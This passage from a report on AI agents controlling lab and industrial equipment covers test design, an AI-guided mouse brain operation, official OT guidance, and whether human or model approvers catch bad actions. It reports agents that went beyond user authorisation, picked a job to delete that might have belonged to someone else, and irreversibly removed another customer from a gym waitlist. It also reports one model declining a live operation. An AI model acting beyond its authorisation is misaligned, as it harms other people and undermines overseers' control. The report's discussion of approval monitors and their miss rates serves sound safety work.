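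| B | 99% | 9 dropped parts at $5 each and 1 damaged press at $20,000 | $20,045 |

Robot B costs a hundred times as much even though it fails a quarter as often, and a short test would probably miss the reason. If the press is damaged once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including such an accident. It would take about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so engineers should deliberately test with jammed parts and wrong positions to find the expensive failures.

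The weights in a benchmark score can also hide unsafe behavior. The laboratory score in W2W-Bench gives 15% to efficiency and 10% to safety, so an agent that works quickly and breaks safety rules can outscore a slow and careful one. In LoopHIL, Shah and colleagues report transmit power separately from task completion, and a run could apparently count as complete while transmitting far too strongly. A useful report on equipment tests would list irreversible failures separately from the average score.

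### Mistakes in AI-run laboratories

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste materials or create safety hazards. Two cases from October 2026 involved wasted materials and something close to a safety hazard, which was narrowly avoided.

In the first test, the company Molecule.one and Google used the model Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's own system to search for a new chemical reaction, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*. The AI systems planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists checked and corrected the plan. Most of the first experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment without the problem ingredient worked, and a revised series produced the desired compound in 37 of 96 attempts.

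Every command in the first series may have been carried out correctly, in which case neither a readback nor a range check would have helped. Reviewing 384 experiments at once is also a poor way to find one shared assumption. A trial with three or four of them would probably have revealed the incompatibility and used far less material.

Some laboratories have a model check the plan before the robot receives it. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that returns its draft protocol to the language model with a checklist of units, transfers and timing. The checklist improved the procedures, while open-ended checks were better at finding wrong chemical amounts but sometimes added needless steps. A person at the laboratory still reviews the protocol before it runs.

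In the other case, Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, let an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 choose a gene therapy for epilepsy, calculate where to inject it and drive a motorised needle into a mouse's brain. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse*, a veterinarian opened the skull, and every irreversible step required human approval. An emergency switch could cut the power to all the motors.

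NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* reports that after a disconnection, the software calculated a target at 34 millimetres on an axis that reaches only 30. A safety check blocked the movement, and the agent did not try again. The team reset the reference point on the skull and told the agent to continue, but the result was the same and it stopped again. The agent was right to stop, because somebody had moved the equipment by hand during an earlier pause and the controller's record of the needle's position no longer matched the real one.

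The check caught this error because the target happened to lie beyond the end of the axis. If the target had been nearer the middle, the same shift would have given a coordinate within the permitted range, and the needle could have gone into the wrong part of the brain. A veterinarian who approved the step from the displayed coordinates would have relied on the same wrong figure as the agent. A sensor that measures the needle's position directly, or a camera check against a mark on the skull, would not depend on the controller's record.

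Stopping also kept the mouse under anaesthetic for longer. Infobae's *Un agente de IA eligió una terapia y la inyectó* (2026) reports that a roughly 45-minute operation took more than an hour. Accounts differ on whether a researcher corrected the code by hand or a second agent did so without being told about the surgery. The company's chief executive says the mouse recovered well. It is not yet known whether the therapy works.

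In an earlier attempt, Claude Opus 5 completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but declined to perform the live operation because something might cut off its output while the needle was in the brain. Any agent can lose its connection or stop in the middle of a job, so equipment like this needs a fixed routine that moves the needle to a safe position without the model.

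## Official guidance on AI in industrial control, and whether human approval works

Exin's team had to approve every irreversible step of the mouse operation. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries similarly recommended that companies running power grids, waterworks and other critical infrastructure keep a person in the loop when AI controls equipment. This helps only if that person can recognise a wrong command, and data on coding agents suggest that people approve most requests.

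### What the agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives official guidance on AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other agencies, including the NSA, the FBI and Australia's cyber agency. *Operational technology* (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels, to show where AI is typically found.

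| Level | Systems | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | They supply data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small predictive models spot unusual readings |
| 2 | Control-room software for one line | Predictive models warn of early faults |
| 3 | Site-wide monitoring | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
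| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents improve business processes |

The table describes common practice and doesn't prohibit anything. But an agent that closes valves through tool calls acts on level 1, well below the levels where the agencies expect to find language models. Hofmann and colleagues' models also acted on level 1 when they operated a Siemens controller. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in, but an agent needs some connection into the plant to operate a valve.

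In a list of risks, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models can make up plausible but false information. This is the guidance's strongest statement about language models. The guidance uses "safety" to mean only physical safety. The rule is hard to apply because whether closing a valve is a safety decision can depend on whether a pump is running.

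The agencies are less strict about control in general. They advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and to be cautious with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensors to bring in a person.

The agencies also want every AI-run process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Reverting does not cancel the agent's last command. If an agent has mistakenly set a furnace to 900 °C, the conventional controller that takes over will hold it at 900 °C. The fallback therefore needs settings known to be good, and the agencies recommend keeping a record of such a state.

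### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The December guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

In May 2026, six of the agencies published a follow-up on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is stricter in one respect, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that a human approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. It deals mainly with office and business computing. NIST, the US standards agency, is planning a separate AI risk profile for operators of critical infrastructure.

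Plants also have older procedures that would catch some of an agent's mistakes. A US guide to OT security published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends that engineers and safety staff review every change beforehand. It also recommends a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change. Comparing the two backups would expose an unintended write like the one on Mars Global Surveyor.

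The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets binding rules for machinery. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. This requirement probably doesn't cover an agent that only operates a production machine, since the agent is not a safety component.

The regulation's rules on ergonomics may be more relevant to human approval. Certifico, a compliance website, reproduces a passage that requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work rate set by the machine. The passage concerns people who operate machinery, but someone at a screen who must approve or reject each command from an agent also has to concentrate for long periods and work at the agent's pace.

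California has twice considered requiring human oversight by law, both times in bills by state senator Jerry McNerney. The first covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure. It would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve every action before it was carried out, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 833*. The California State Senate reports that it passed there by 36 votes to 0, but an Assembly committee was still holding it in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). The second bill covered power and gas utilities, and GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) records that McNerney had it moved to the inactive file in May 2026.

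### Reasons to keep a human approver

McNerney's main argument is that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", as he wrote in a statement in a California State Assembly analysis of the first bill.

CISA and its partners give more practical reasons for involving operators in decisions. Operators know the context and can detect errors, and taking part keeps them trained for emergencies. The agencies also hold humans ultimately responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use.

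Context is the most convincing of these reasons. An operator may know that a crew is working on line B this morning, but an agent has that information only if somebody has entered it into a system the agent can read.

Preserving staff skills is a weaker reason to require human approval. The agencies are right that staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment by hand, which they need for falling back to manual control. But approving requests all day gives them practice in reading requests rather than running the plant. Regular shifts under manual control would preserve the skill better.

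A company can also blame the person who clicked "approve" for an error that the screen did not show, much as nuclear plants disciplined operators instead of fixing bad labels. An earlier version of McNerney's second bill addressed this by requiring that reviewers have relevant expertise, enough information and time, and the freedom to reject a proposal without suffering for it. It also prohibited workflows and performance targets that made rejection impractical. The latest amendment deleted these requirements but still required enough staff for "meaningful" review. The deleted requirements would be a good starting point for any plant that introduces approvals.

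### Reasons to drop approval in some places

Anthropic, which sells coding agents, opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would rather people be able to monitor an agent and step in.

Supporters of human approval acknowledge that it is not always practical. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. McNerney's first bill made an exception where prior approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation. Some equipment, such as the protective relays that disconnect a faulty power line, must act too quickly for a person to approve each action.

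A more basic objection is that people may approve requests out of habit. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 had the wrong target and the rest were fine, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether approval works would require mixing requests with known errors into the ordinary ones and counting how many of the faulty ones people reject. Anthropic reports no such test. A plant could run one safely by having a program block the test requests even if the operator approves them.

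### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic also measured how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

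Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, though the company notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The product's default settings also push new users towards approvals.

Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed suits software, which people can test before release. Anthropic itself describes software as unusually easy to oversee this way. On a production line, the interruption may come after the agent has already done irreversible damage. The data therefore support dropping approval for actions that people can undo, but provide little evidence about actions they can't.

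People were also less involved in difficult work. On Anthropic's public developer interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. In a plant, the long and complicated jobs may be the ones that most need a person.

Of 998,481 tool calls on that interface, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so 0.8% is a poor estimate for a plant that mixes chemicals or sprays paint. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the irreversible actions had a person's approval.

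### Letting another model approve

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with a second model that decides which actions to block. It checks every action except reading information and editing files in the user's project. Those edits are exempt because version control can undo them.

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

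Cursor, which makes the coding tool that PocketOS used, has a similar system. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. Users have far fewer requests to read, but these figures don't measure how many bad actions get through.

Anthropic advises against using its system in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In its May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Extra agents, like second checkers in nuclear plants, help only if they have separate sources of information.

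### What a request has to show

One of Anthropic's examples is a wrong-target error. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The new system is meant to block such actions.

However, the second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides everything else from it so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text can influence it. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the second model cannot determine whether the agent looked up that identifier or invented it.

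A person who sees only "Close valve 12 on line B?" can judge whether closing valve 12 makes sense, but not whether the command will reach valve 12. To be useful, an approval request needs to include information from outside the agent.

| What the screen shows | Where it comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original order: "Close valve 12, line B" | The plant's work orders | The agent changed or invented the target |
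| The device's own serial number, and the valve registered under it | The device, read just before the request | The gateway table has shifted, or two devices have swapped addresses |
| The present state: valve open, flow 40 litres a minute, pump running | The device and a separate flow meter | The valve is already closed, or closing it now would damage the pump |
| The expected effect: "Flow on line B will stop, and tank 4 will no longer fill" | A plan of the plant, not the agent's summary | The order itself is wrong, or someone still needs the flow |

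Software should check the serial number against the register and refuse the command if they don't match. People are bad at comparing long numbers, and the operator at Bugey opened the wrong valve even though the label in front of him was correct. The approver then only has to judge the last two rows, which require knowledge of the plant.

As with a plan for flashing a board, the software should reread the device's identity and state after the approval, and the approval should expire after a short time.

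Many valves have no serial number that the controller can read, because it only switches a pair of wires. If an installer has crossed the wires of valves 12 and 13, the screen will still look right. Where a small movement is harmless, the controller can close the valve by a tenth and check that the flow on line B changes. If the flow on line A changes instead, the test has revealed the crossed wires before the valve did any damage.

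### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

No one can properly read 2,000 requests a day to approve an AI agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which a plant could do using three groups.

| Group | Example | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Read a temperature | None |
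| Can be undone in time | Close valve 12 with the pump off | Software checks the target and limits, and saves the old state |
| Cannot be undone, or nobody knows | Add acid to a tank | The same checks, and then a person approves |

To see how much sorting helps, suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which one in 10,000 has the wrong target and 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. If wrong targets are just as common among the irreversible actions, then without any check an irreversible action would hit the wrong target once every 625 days on average. The following table uses invented figures for the share of errors caught.

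| Who approves what | Requests a day | Errors the person catches | An irreversible error gets through once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 2,000 | 30% | 893 days |
| A person approves only irreversible actions | 16 | 90% | 6,250 days, or 17 years |

At two minutes each, the 16 requests take about half an hour. The reviewer sees less than 1% of the actions but lets through a seventh as many irreversible errors. This advantage disappears if many of a plant's actions are irreversible. If 10% were, the reviewer would get 200 requests a day, spend more than six and a half hours on them, and soon be as tired as before.

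Engineers can then reduce the number of irreversible actions. If the controller always stops the pump before it closes the valve, closing the valve no longer needs approval. Approving a whole sequence at once, as the rover team did, also reduces the number of requests.

Sorting commands by whether they need approval can miss wrong targets, because the classification is based on the intended device. Suppose valve 12 carries water and needs no approval to operate, while valve 13 releases acid into a tank. If an agent sends the wrong number and opens valve 13, the irreversible action happens without anyone having seen a request. The software should classify the command by the device that will receive it. If it can't identify that device, it should apply the strictest rule for any device the tool can reach.

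It also matters whether the agent itself can undo the action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class, then could not reverse the change. An engineer who sorts actions by whether they can be undone should test the reversal using the agent's own permissions.

Repeating a harmless action can also cause damage. Starting a large motor once does no harm, but ten starts in an hour may overheat its windings. A limit on the number of starts can prevent this because, unlike a label on each start, it accounts for repetition.

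### Why an emergency stop can't replace approval

If approvals tire operators, a plant might instead let the agent work and give the operator a stop button. This works for a conveyor belt carrying boxes to the wrong place. It requires that somebody notices the problem in time and that stopping is safe.

Often a person has no time to intervene. Noticing that something is wrong and pushing a button takes roughly a second, so an industrial press that closes in 0.3 seconds crushes whatever is in it before the operator's hand moves. A fuse on a microchip burns and a switch arcs just as fast. Mars Global Surveyor's operators had five months to act, but nobody knew that anything was wrong.

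Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Some chemical reactions produce heat, which a stirrer spreads so that the cooling system can remove it. If an emergency stop halts the stirrer, part of the mixture may overheat. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power fails, unless it has a backup supply. In the mouse operation, the emergency switch cut power to the motors, so using it would have left the needle wherever it was.

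A stop button may only end the agent's program, and that doesn't close a valve the agent has opened or cool a furnace it has heated. An operator needs one control that takes away the agent's access and another that brings the equipment to a safe state, and should know which is which.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. This is good advice before the first command of a job, but less useful partway through. If an agent opens a tank's inlet and then stops to ask a question before opening the outlet, the tank keeps filling while the agent waits for an answer. For each step, engineers should decide in advance what the equipment does if no further command arrives, and program the plant's own controller to do it. In this example, the controller would close the inlet when the tank reaches a set level, whether or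 not anyone has answered.
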